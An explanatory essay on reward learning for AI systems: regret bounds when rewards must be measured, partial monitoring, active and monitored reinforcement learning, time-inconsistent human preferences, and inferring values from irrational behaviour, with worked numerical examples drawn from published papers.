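The formula leaves out the difficulty of learning how the environment works. Kosoy says this adds a second term, which shrinks faster and so disappears in the limit. She warns that it could still matter in practice, since a realistic model may have exponentially many states.

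### Why the rate is a cube root

A rough calculation gives the same exponent. Suppose each experiment loses the AI one step's worth of reward, and ignore the dimensions, constants and logarithms. If the AI runs one experiment every T steps, it loses an average of 1/T per step to experiments. Over a horizon of N = 1/(1 − γ) steps, it gets N/T measurements. Their average has an error of about √(T/N), and the AI loses about that much per step by acting on imperfect estimates. The table shows both losses for a horizon of a million steps.

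| Average episode (T) | Measurements | Loss from experiments | Loss from errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.033 |

Longer episodes spend a smaller share of time on experiments but supply fewer measurements. The loss from time spent on experiments is 1/T, and the loss from having few measurements is √(T/N). They are equal when T = N^(1/3), and each is then N^(−1/3), or (1 − γ)^(1/3). An experiment may take τ + t_est steps instead of one, because measuring takes time and may leave the room in a mess. The best T then grows as (τ + t_est)^(2/3) and the regret as (τ + t_est)^(1/3), as in Kosoy's formula.

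An AI with a perceptible reward measures it automatically at every step, so its error after N steps is about 1/√N. Kosoy proved a rate of (1 − γ)^(1/2) for this case in an earlier essay, *dimensional regret without resets*. She adapted the method of Osband and Van Roy, who showed in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* that regret can depend on the dimensions of a class of models instead of the number of states. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) gives the same square-root rate for an algorithm that also draws new hypotheses at random times.

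When 1 − γ is one in a million, the rates are 0.01 for a measured reward and 0.001 for a perceptible one. The logarithms raise them to about 0.024 and 0.0037. The relative gap widens as the horizon grows. Cutting regret tenfold requires a horizon 100 times as long if the reward is perceptible, and 1,000 times as long if the AI has to measure it.

The theorem is a worst-case result, and it greatly overstates how much reward the robot has to lose. Suppose a weighing takes 10 steps and the robot may need another 20 to tidy up. At the same γ, Kosoy's formula for T gives episodes of about 400 steps. The robot would keep weighing balls every 400 steps for ever, and could lose 7% of its reward. With an accurate balance, one weighing would be enough, and a better algorithm would stop experimenting once it had learnt what it needed.

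### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 2 requires τ to be finite, which rules out traps. Kosoy notes that this is stronger than a ban on losing long-term value on average, because no action may lose any long-term value. The condition covers experiments too, so the theorem would not apply if the robot could test a ball only by dissolving it in acid and nobody replaced the ball.

The theorem also requires the AI to see the full state of the room, though it doesn't need to know the state's reward. Kosoy left hidden states for later work because the analysis is more complicated. So the theorem covers the robot example but not the one with Clippy's shuttered box, where the AI can't see the paperclips without ruining them.

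The experiment must have a limited average length in every environment. Theorem 1 guarantees only that the experiment ends, so its average length could still be infinite. Kosoy shows that the average is finite if distant predictions matter little enough. It is enough that any two environments with the same predictions for *n* steps differ in reward by at most a constant times λⁿ, for some λ below 1.

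Finally, the designer must supply the reward function and its experiment. The robot learns which metal is heavier, but it doesn't learn that the user wants the balls sorted by weight. An AI could learn the user's values this way only if the experiment consisted of asking the user, and the reward were whatever the user would answer on average.

### Games with limited feedback

Kosoy proved only an upper limit, so a better algorithm might have a better rate. Her first limit for perceptible rewards in environments that never reset was also a cube root, and she later improved it to a square root.

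The best evidence that measured rewards are harder to learn comes from **partial monitoring** games. In each round, the learner chooses an action and the environment chooses an outcome. One table gives the loss for each combination of action and outcome, and another gives the signal. The learner knows both tables but sees only the signal, not the loss. According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012), Piccolboni and Schindelhauer introduced these games in 2001 and showed that regret after *n* rounds either grows in proportion to *n* or can be kept to the order of *n*^(3/4). Later work reduced this bound to *n*^(2/3).

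*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011), by Antos, Bartók and colleagues, sorted almost all games with two outcomes into four classes, called trivial, easy, hard and hopeless. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for all finite games. The table illustrates the classes with an AI that serves the user one of two teas every morning. The last column ignores constants and logarithms.

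| Class | What the AI can find out | Worst-case total regret | Average over a million mornings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial | Nothing, but one tea is always at least as good | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | The user rates every cup | *n*^(1/2) | 0.001 |
| Hard | The user rates a cup only if asked, and asking has a cost | *n*^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| Hopeless | The user never rates a cup | *n* | Does not shrink |

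The easy and hard classes have the same rates as perceptible and measured rewards, respectively. Kosoy's example with T₊ and T₋, where the AI always receives the same observation, is in the hopeless class.

To see why asking makes the problem hard, suppose one tea is better than the other by Δ. The AI needs about 1/Δ² ratings to learn which is better. If ratings add nothing to its loss, it loses at most Δ per cup while it learns, or about 1/Δ in total. If each rating adds 1 to the loss, it loses about 1/Δ². In either case, it could instead never learn which tea is better and lose about Δ*n* over *n* mornings. Over a million mornings, the worst Δ when ratings add nothing is 0.001, where learning and not learning each lose about 1,000. When each rating adds 1, the worst Δ is 0.01, where each loses about 10,000. No schedule of questions avoids this loss, because the AI has to either accept the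 loss from the ratings or do without them.

By the same calculation, the loss is small if one tea is clearly better, since a difference of 0.3 takes only about 11 ratings to detect. The cube-root rate therefore applies when the teas are so similar that choosing the wrong one loses little reward per cup. This lower limit doesn't quite match Theorem 2, because in partial monitoring the difference between the teas can shrink as *n* grows, whereas Kosoy fixes the prior before letting γ approach 1. But no algorithm can achieve a square-root rate for every possible difference at once.

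Whether a game is easy or hard depends on which actions provide the information. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) explains that in any game that isn't hopeless, the learner can estimate the difference between two actions' losses. In an easy game, it can do so using only actions at least as good as those two, while in a hard game it sometimes has to take a worse action to get the information.

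A designer may therefore be able to make a hard problem easy. If the bins had scales under them, the robot would learn which metal is heavier as it sorted, and would no longer need to stop for experiments.

### Paying to see the reward

In **active reinforcement learning**, the AI receives a reward at every step but sees it only if it pays a fixed query cost *c*. Kosoy describes this as a special case of her setting. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies how an AI should decide when to pay. It starts with **bandits**, problems with no states, where the AI repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. Bandits with paid queries belong to the hard class.

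The best strategy in such a bandit is to query for a while and then stop for good. An AI that doesn't query learns nothing, so it faces the same decision at the next step with less time left to use the answer. But calculating exactly when to stop is impractical. With six options that each give a reward of 0 or 1, and 10,000 rounds, the calculation involves on the order of 10⁴⁸ possible belief states.

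Posterior sampling can't determine when to query, because paying to see a reward is always worse by *c* than taking the same action without looking. An AI that considers only the value of its next query stops too early, since one more result rarely changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many queries in a row it would take to change which option looks best. The AI pays if the total cost of those queries is less than a multiple of the regret it expects from committing now.

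They tested this rule over 10,000 rounds with query costs of 2 and 50. It did not quite beat the best of the other methods at either cost, but it was more reliable across both. Some of the other methods did not account for the query cost and did badly when it was high.

When the environment has multiple states, the AI also has to decide where to query. Krueger and colleagues used a small environment shaped like a long Y, where every route follows the same path until a fork near the end. The rewards on the shared path can't affect any decision, so the AI should query only the two rewards at the ends of the branches. Methods that estimated the value of each piece of information did better than methods that queried every state equally often. In a straight chain of ten states, the ranking reversed, and at a query cost of 10, never querying did remarkably well. Each run lasted 4,096 episodes,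 and Krueger and colleagues caution that these tests are not a rigorous evaluation.

How much an AI should query depends on where its environment forks. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes an environment that forks at the start, where the AI should query everywhere because every reward affects which branch is better. When few rewards affect its choices, an AI can sometimes act perfectly while knowing very little of the user's reward function, but it may have to start learning again when its options change.

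### Rewards that a monitor can hide

Active reinforcement learning assumes that the AI can always observe its reward at a cost. A household robot often can't, because its owner may be out. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds a **monitor** to the environment, with its own states, actions and costs. The monitor determines whether the AI sees its reward or a blank. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it sees a blank, but the spill has the same negative reward as when the owner is home.

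Parisi and colleagues tested five ways of handling blanks on a grid of nine cells. The AI earns 1 for reaching a goal, and in two of the three versions it loses 10 for stepping on a penalty cell. In the simple and penalty versions, it can choose to see its reward at any step, but loses 0.2 each time. In the button version, it has to walk to a button to turn monitoring on or off, and loses 0.2 for every step that monitoring is on. The table shows which methods had learnt the best policy after 10,000 steps. The results were the same in all 100 runs.

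| Treatment of a blank | Simple | Penalty | Button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as 0 | No | No | No |
| Ignore that step | No | No | No |
| Learn task and monitoring values separately, then maximise their sum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learn them separately, then choose the task action first | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predict the missing reward from rewards seen earlier | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An AI that counted blanks as 0 walked over the penalty cells when monitoring was off. An AI that ignored blanks learnt to reach the goal only while monitored. The last method worked because it predicts the reward from the cell and the move alone, so once the AI has seen a penalty, it expects the same penalty there whether or not monitoring is on. An AI that saw every reward still learnt faster, up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

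Parisi and colleagues prove that the last method finds the best policy if the AI can keep returning to every state, can see each reward in some circumstances, and has a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or a blank. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) points out that learning can be difficult even if only a few rewards are hidden and the others are informative.

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, drop the condition that every reward must be visible sometimes. A common way to make an AI explore is to add a bonus to rewards it has rarely seen and shrink the bonus as it sees them more often. If a reward is never visible, its bonus never shrinks, and the AI pursues it for ever. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore make the AI assume the worst about any reward it has not yet seen. With this rule alone, the AI might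 never try an action whose reward is merely hard to see, so they alternate it with a second rule that sends the AI to look for such rewards. They give the first limit on how much experience an algorithm needs in this setting, and their algorithm learnt faster than the earlier method in more than four dozen tests.

In one example of the pessimistic rule, an AI can go up to some gold, right to a snake, or left to something it can never see, which is either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The AI goes up, even if the treasure is there. The policy is cautious, but nothing the AI observed supports it. Applied to Alice's donations, the rule would treat a charity as if it achieved nothing when nobody could ever check its results.

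An AI can also generalise from the rewards it has seen. Parisi and colleagues suggest that a robot whose owner never watches it water the plants might still learn not to spill water while doing so, from the owner's reactions to spills at the sink. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) studies this kind of learning with function approximation, which estimates unseen rewards from similar cases. Generalising can't help if the AI never sees any rewards, and the designer has to hope that the user would also consider the cases similar.

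### When the instrument is a person

In most of these settings, the reward is revealed by something that behaves like a measuring instrument, which is more convenient than a user who has to answer questions.

Krueger and colleagues assume that a person's answer arrives at once, concerns only what the AI has just done and always has the same cost. They acknowledge that keeping a person on call is costly, and that an AI may act much faster than anyone can respond. The most efficient method in the earlier table uses 10,000 measurements in a million steps. At one minute per answer, that would take the user 167 hours, or about four working weeks. The cost of each answer would probably also rise over that time as the user became more annoyed.

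People also make mistakes. Kosoy's theorem allows random mistakes but not systematic ones, because the experiment has to be right on average. If the user always overrates neat-looking bins by 0.1, the estimate will still be wrong by 0.1 after 10,000 answers. Parisi and colleagues' proof assumes a truthful monitor, which can't make even random mistakes of its own, though they think this assumption may not be strictly necessary. A real owner may praise the robot out of politeness or fail to notice the water behind the sofa.

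Finally, these methods treat the reward function as fixed. Combining last year's answers with today's makes sense only if both measure the same thing. But a user may want at night to get up at six, and at six want to stay in bed. Both answers can be honest, and their average may be a reward function the user never had.

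## Dynamically inconsistent rewards: a different reward function at each moment

A model with dynamically inconsistent rewards gives a person a different reward function at each moment. For example, someone may decide at night to get up at six, then prefer to stay in bed when six comes. Their preference can change even if they aren't confused and nothing unexpected happens overnight, because their values depend on how far away the morning is.

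Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when people will carry out today's best plan if they are free to reconsider it later. In his example, how much he values champagne next 26 September can depend on the date itself, which is his birthday, and on how near it is. Only the nearness changes as time passes, and this change can make him abandon a plan even if everything has gone as he expected.

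*On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) proposed a simple formula for this effect in a model of how generations care about each other. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) applied it to the successive selves of one person. A reward now has weight 1, and a reward *t* days away has weight βδ*ᵗ*. If β is below 1, the person has a **present bias**, because every delayed reward loses a fixed share of its value. Laibson illustrates the formula with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. The arithmetic is easier with β = ½ and δ = 1, which halves the value of every delayed reward, however long the delay.

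Suppose the tomatoes in the greenhouse are worth 6 if the AI picks them on Tuesday and 10 if it leaves them until Wednesday.

| | Pick on Tuesday | Pick on Wednesday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value to Monday's self | 3 | 5 |
| Value to Tuesday's self | 6 | 5 |

On Monday both harvests are in the future, so both lose half their value and the user would rather wait for the later one. On Tuesday only the later harvest loses half its value, so the user would rather pick right away. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people reverse their preferences about money in the same way. These people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer $100 that day to $110 the next.

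### Four AIs and a padlock

An AI could respond to this reversal in at least four ways. Suppose that on Monday it can padlock the greenhouse until Wednesday, which lowers its reward by 1.

| The AI | Its forecast for Tuesday | Buys the padlock? | Outcome | Value to Monday's self |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serves Monday's self for good | It will wait | No | 10 on Wednesday | 5 |
| Serves whoever is present, one day at a time | None | No | 6 on Tuesday | 3 |
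| Serves whoever is present and expects to keep to today's plan | It will wait | No | 6 on Tuesday | 3 |
| Serves whoever is present and solves the game between the selves | It will pick | Yes | 10 on Wednesday, after paying 1 on Monday | 4 |

The AI that always serves Monday's self doesn't need a padlock, because it will ignore Tuesday's self anyway. The AI that considers only the current day's reward sees only that the padlock reduces today's reward by 1. The naive planner thinks the padlock is a waste, because it expects to wait on Tuesday without one. Strotz called people who make this mistake spendthrifts.

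The last AI reasons backwards from Tuesday, when it will serve Tuesday's self. That self prefers 6 to 5, so without a padlock the AI will pick. Monday's self therefore gets 3 without the padlock and 5 − 1 = 4 with it, and would benefit from buying it at any price below 2. The padlock leaves Tuesday's self worse off by 1, with a harvest worth 5 instead of 6.

Planning naively can be worse than not planning at all. Suppose there is no padlock, but a neighbour offers 4 for the whole crop on Monday. The AI that takes one day at a time accepts. The naive planner refuses because it expects 5, but Monday's self ends up with only 3.

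Strotz called buying the padlock "precommitment". When no padlock was available, he recommended "consistent planning", which means choosing the best of the plans that later selves will carry out. He precommitted himself by taking his salary in twelve instalments a year instead of nine, although this meant giving up some interest.

In Laibson's model, people can hold an asset that they must start to sell one period before they get the money. The self in each period keeps wealth in this form so that the next self can't spend it. At the end of 1994, American households held over two-thirds of their $28.5 trillion in domestic assets in forms that are hard to sell quickly, such as houses and pensions, though they also had other reasons to do so. Laibson suggests that easy credit may harm people by weakening such commitments. An AI that made all of a user's savings available at once could harm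 them in the same way.

### Which preferences are consistent

Lattimore and Hutter worked out exactly which ways of discounting avoid the problem. Write *d*(*k*, *t*) for the weight that the self at time *k* gives to a reward at time *t*. They prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each *k*, there is a number α*ₖ* such that

*d*(*k*, *t*) = α*ₖ* × *d*(1, *t*) for every *t* ≥ *k*.

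Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best. Any other change alters the relative weight of some pair of dates, which reverses some choice between rewards on those dates. On Monday the agent weights Tuesday and Wednesday at ½ and ½, but on Tuesday it weights them at 1 and ½, so no single multiplier turns Monday's weights into Tuesday's.

If the weights depend only on the delay, only ordinary discounting by γᵗ is consistent, as Strotz had shown for continuous time. An agent that counts all rewards equally up to a fixed retirement date is also consistent, because the date doesn't move, but an agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead is inconsistent, because its end date keeps moving.

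Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a dynamically inconsistent agent earns nothing. It amounts to a fruit that is worth ½ today, ⅔ tomorrow, ¾ the day after and so on, and that the agent can pick only once. An agent that counts today and tomorrow equally and ignores everything later will always plan to pick the fruit tomorrow, so it never picks it. Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in γ, do little harm, because the first self's loss has an upper limit that shrinks to zero as the selves' weights get closer together.

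*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls time inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning", because the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. That is true of the naive planner, but the AI that buys the padlock predicts its actions perfectly and its selves at different times still disagree. Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* that people who care about their overall well-being in all future periods, and not only about each period's pleasure, are necessarily time-inconsistent.

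For example, suppose a person's well-being each day is that day's pleasure, plus 0.4 of the next day's well-being, plus 0.2 of the well-being on the day after that. If Wednesday is the last day, then on Monday, Tuesday's pleasure has a weight of 0.4. Wednesday's pleasure counts both directly and through Tuesday's well-being, for a total weight of 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36. So on Monday, Wednesday's pleasure counts 90% as much as Tuesday's, but on Tuesday it counts only 40% as much. Yet the person's concern for tomorrow's well-being as a whole hardly seems irrational.

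### A matrix of rewards

In Kosoy's 2019 model, the reward function depends on the state of the environment instead of the date. The person in state *s* gives every state *t*, including *s*, a reward *r*(*s*, *t*). These rewards form a square matrix with one row for each state the person can be in and one column for each state they judge. The harvest table is part of such a matrix. The model also covers changes in what a user wants that have nothing to do with delay, such as those caused by anger. If all the rows are the same, the model reduces to an ordinary reward function on states.

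Kosoy models each state as a player in a game that chooses the AI's action in that state. The AI should learn to play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own action.

She considers this a more elegant way to model "corruption", which she had previously represented by a single variable. Suppose a salesman can talk the user into wanting a useless heater. The persuaded user has a row of the matrix like everyone else. The user's calm self can give being persuaded a very low reward, so the AI has a reason to keep the salesman away. But if the salesman succeeds, the persuaded self controls the AI, and an equilibrium gives that self's wishes full weight in that state.

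Kosoy suggests two protocols for the AI to learn the matrix. In the simpler one, each time the AI visits a state, it learns how the current self values every state it has visited before. In the other, it can ask about only one previously visited state per visit. With 100 states, the matrix has 10,000 entries. If the answers are exact and the AI can tour the states in order, the simpler protocol needs about two tours, or 200 visits, while the other needs at least 10,000 visits.

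Both protocols allow questions only about the past. On the first Monday, the AI can't find out what Monday's self thinks of a harvest on Wednesday, because there hasn't been one yet. It has to wait until the next Monday, and the answer is useful only if the user has the same values every Monday. Kosoy also mentions a more complicated version in which an advisor makes some of the decisions, following the current state's reward function.

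In this model, a policy's regret is the most that any player could gain by changing only its own action, so a policy in equilibrium has zero regret. Without a padlock, picking on Tuesday has zero regret, even though Monday's self gets 3 and wanted 5. Waiting has a regret of 1, because Tuesday's self could gain 1 by picking. Kosoy proposes looking for a proof that some learning algorithm achieves a small regret, but does not give one. Such a proof would show that the AI had settled the conflict between the selves in a stable way, though the result could still be bad for some of them.

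### When all the selves agree

Even people with the same goal can end up in a bad equilibrium. If two friends are each waiting at a different café from the one they both prefer, neither gains by moving alone. Kosoy claims that this can't happen in her game when all the selves have the same rewards, because the equilibrium condition becomes the Bellman equation:

V(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [*r*(*s*) + γ × the expected V of the next state].

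The equation requires the best action in every state, given the values of the states that could follow. A policy that satisfies it everywhere is optimal.

A Nash equilibrium doesn't require players to choose the best action in states that they never reach. Suppose the morning's player can stop, which is worth 1 to both players, or continue to the afternoon. The afternoon's player can then go left, worth 0 to both, or right, worth 2 to both. The policy "stop in the morning, and go left in the afternoon" is a Nash equilibrium worth 1, although the best policy is worth 2. The morning's player would get 0 by continuing, so it has no reason to change. The afternoon's player never gets to move, so it would gain nothing by changing to "right".

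Kosoy's claim is correct if each player judges its action as though the game had started in its own state. The afternoon's player must then choose "right" whether or not the afternoon comes, so the morning's player will continue. An equilibrium that meets this stronger condition is **subgame-perfect**. Lattimore and Hutter prove a version of the claim for selves who differ only in how they discount. If the discounting is consistent, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives every self the highest possible value.

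The difference matters for learning. Suppose the game accidentally continues to the afternoon 1% of the time, even if the morning's player stops. The afternoon's player could then gain an expected 0.02 (1% of 2) by going right. The bad policy therefore has a regret of only 0.02 under the plain Nash condition, yet it loses about half the available reward. A useful regret bound would have to hold separately in every state, including those the AI rarely visits.

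### Several equilibria, or none

When the selves disagree, there may be more than one subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the fruit example, if tomorrow's self is going to pick, today's self prefers to wait, because waiting gives it ⅔ and picking gives it ½. If tomorrow's self is going to wait, today's self should pick, because it doesn't care about anything after tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter find exactly two equilibria, one in which the odd-numbered selves would pick and one in which the even-numbered selves would. The first self gets ½ in the first equilibrium and ⅔ in the second. It moves first and could choose the better one, but other games may have no such obvious choice.

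Laibson proves that his savers have a single equilibrium if their incomes don't vary too much. Lattimore and Hutter see having to choose between equilibria as another reason to use consistent discounting. This is good advice for someone designing an agent from scratch, but a designer who wants to serve a particular user can't choose how the user discounts.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that the game can't always be simplified to a single set of discount weights, because in some environments no such set makes the equilibrium policy optimal. A reward that depends on the whole history could make that policy optimal, but such a reward can do the same for any policy.

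The kind of solution Strotz wanted may also not exist. The economists Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari gave an example of this in 1973. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) builds on their example to show that consistent planning may not be well defined when there are infinitely many choices.

Suppose, in the tomato example, that there is no padlock, but Monday's self can pay for a bribe that Tuesday's self gets only if it waits. A bribe of *b* makes waiting worth 5 + *b* on Tuesday, against 6 for picking. Any bribe above 1 therefore works, and Monday's self wants the smallest one that does. If Tuesday's self picks when *b* is exactly 1, there is no best bribe, because for every bribe that works, a smaller one also works.

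A rule that resolves ties in favour of the previous self would fix this, since a bribe of 1 would then be enough. But with three or more selves, two earlier selves may want the same tie resolved differently. Gul and Pesendorfer propose a well-defined approximation that can't be distinguished from Strotz's rule by observing choices. Lattimore and Hutter avoid the problem by allowing only finitely many actions and observations. They prove that a subgame-perfect equilibrium then always exists, as long as rewards are bounded and the distant future matters little enough.

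### Whose reward should count?

An equilibrium gives each self control over its own moment. Other designs give one self priority or combine the selves into a new reward function. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, compares several of these using a person with two kinds of reward, long-term rewards L and short-term rewards S such as food. At time *t*, the person wants to maximise

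R(*t*) = Σ*ₖ* [γ₁*ᵏ* L(*t* + *k*) + γ₂*ᵏ* S(*t* + *k*)], for *k* = 0, 1, 2, …,

where γ₂ is smaller than γ₁. The person plans for the long term but gives in to short-term rewards when they are close.

One option is to use today's reward function forever. Armstrong objects that this almost eliminates the short-term rewards. With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.5, a long-term reward ten days from now has a weight of 0.90 and a short-term one 0.001, so from the tenth day on, the AI would rarely let the user have cake.

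Another option is to make the two discount factors equal. If both are 0.99, the total weight of a small daily pleasure rises from 2 to 100, and the AI's long-term plans may consist largely of small pleasures such as cake.

Armstrong's third option is to look at how the person typically lives and choose a consistent reward that produces a similar life, perhaps with slightly less cake. This seems closest to what most people would accept, but it assumes the person's current habits are roughly what they want. A commenter on *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* doubted that the formula describes human decisions well enough to help people who want to change.

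Kosoy replied to Armstrong that freezing seems correct "by definition". If someone with reward function R designs a new agent now, the rational choice by R's standards is to give the agent R. Armstrong's complaint about the cake then fails, because today's self doesn't care much about cake in ten days. Freezing also needn't be tyrannical, because if today's self wants later selves to be able to change their minds, R can include that wish.

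However, the argument works equally well on any other day, so it supports an AI that waits when applied on Monday and one that picks when applied on Tuesday. It correctly predicts what the user will ask for at each moment, but it doesn't explain why the moment when someone first switches on the AI should determine everything afterwards. Kosoy's game between the selves avoids this arbitrary choice of date, but it allows outcomes like Tuesday's early harvest.

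Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers. The eldest starts out controlling the income from an estate, and each year the brother in charge dies and the next takes over. Asking what the person really wants is like asking what the brothers really want. Strotz thought the ethical issues were "basically unanswered if not unanswerable", but he suggested that people be free to bind themselves for a period that starts a couple of years from now, when no date in it is close enough to be tempting. He was more worried about decisions that accept later costs for immediate pleasure. For the tomatoes, this would mean asking the user well before the harvest and giving less weight to an answer on Tuesday.

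### Combining objectives with different time preferences

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) treats a similar conflict as a problem of combining objectives. The objectives can belong to one person or to several, such as a couple who share a household robot. In his main example, an agent chooses each day between play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the discounted total from play plus the discounted total from work.

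| Plan | Value today |
| --- | --- |
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same choice and reaches the same conclusion, so it plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Solving the game between the selves may not help. If each day's self ignores what earlier selves did, it should play, because playing gives it 0.5 instead of 0.3 and doesn't change what the others do. Every self then gets 1.00, though each would prefer the 3.00 it would get if they all worked. A better equilibrium is possible if the selves can remember, with each self working if all the earlier ones did and playing otherwise. They all work in this equilibrium, because a self that played would make all the later ones play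 too and get 1.00 instead of 3.00.

Pitis proves that no Markov way of combining the objectives solves this problem in general. He requires the combined preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, to be consistent over time, and to rank two options equally whenever every objective does. He also requires the method to work for any discount factors and to take every objective into account.

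The proof starts with two policies that are equally good for work but not for play. The combined preference between them depends only on play, so delaying the choice by a day must halve the difference. If two policies are equally good for play but not for work, delaying the choice by a day must multiply the difference by 0.9. A Markov reward has only one discount factor for a given state and action, so it can't meet both requirements. If all the objectives had the same discount factor, there would be no conflict.

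The agent can avoid this inconsistency by letting the weights of its objectives depend on the past. Each day, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. Both weights start at 1, so on the first day play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, and the agent plays. On the second day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The agent works from then on. It needs to remember only one extra number for each objective, the current weight.

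These weights are the same as the first self's, so the solution in effect freezes the reward. Pitis acknowledges this and considers it a strong argument against requiring complete consistency over a long period, because people's preferences change and they shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences. He suggests two compromises. The AI could reset the weights every N steps, which in this example means a day of play every N days. Or it could use "historical discounting", in which each day's weight is η times the inherited weight plus (1 − η) times the weight the present self would choose.

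He tested historical discounting on an agent whose preferences change over the first ten days, until it values play only as an occasional day off.

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first self |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
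| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the first self loses only 0.002 and later selves still get their days off. The loss is small because a reward 50 days away has a weight of only about 0.005, even under the more patient of the first self's objectives. A first self that cared almost as much about next year as about today would lose more by sharing control.

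## Learning from people who are inconsistent or who change

To share control among a person's selves, an AI needs to know what each self values. It would have to infer this from what people do and say, but people often act against their own values. The AI may also change those values while learning them.

### Separating values from mistakes

**Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL)** infers a reward function from behaviour. It usually assumes that people choose the best actions for their reward function, apart from random mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption and describes a person by a reward function R and a **planner** *p*, a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An AI observes only the resulting behaviour,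 *p*(R).

Suppose the user sets an alarm for six every night and switches it off every morning. Each row of this table fits that behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function | What the AI concludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the user does, 0 for anything else | The user wants to set alarms and ignore them |
| Acts this way whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | The user wants nothing |
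| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the user does, 0 for anything else | The user always does the opposite of what they want |
| Plans sensibly at night and gives in to temptation in the morning | Positive for getting up at six | The user wants to get up |

Observing the user more doesn't help, because any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with the right planner. The AI could predict everything the user does and still not know what they want.

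Whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. For example, suppose the AI chooses between two feeds, and the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. The largest possible regret is 2. If the AI tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever feed is right, and no other policy has a better worst case.

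Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Any planner and reward function that fit the user's behaviour can serve as a program for producing it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The first three rows add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Simplicity also can't distinguish the user's values from their opposite, because reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse it back leaves the behaviour the same and makes the description hardly any longer.

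The fourth row probably needs a much longer description, because it has to specify the user's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would include facts like this. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, but they can't prove it because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible".

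People judge each other's values and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share **normative assumptions** about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that they can't have learnt these from observation alone. Designers would have to give the AI some of these assumptions.

One option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand, and she calls even though her opponent Bob is betting very confidently. She may want to win money and think she is ahead because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think he is ahead because of his confidence. The two reward functions are opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could read the code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner.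 With a human, the researcher would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards.

### Adding a model of the bias

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, supply such assumptions by specifying which mistakes a person might make. In their model, people can have false beliefs, choose somewhat at random, and discount hyperbolically, which means multiplying the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*). Hyperbolic discounting causes the same reversals as present bias. People who foresee these reversals are called sophisticated, and those who don't are called naive.

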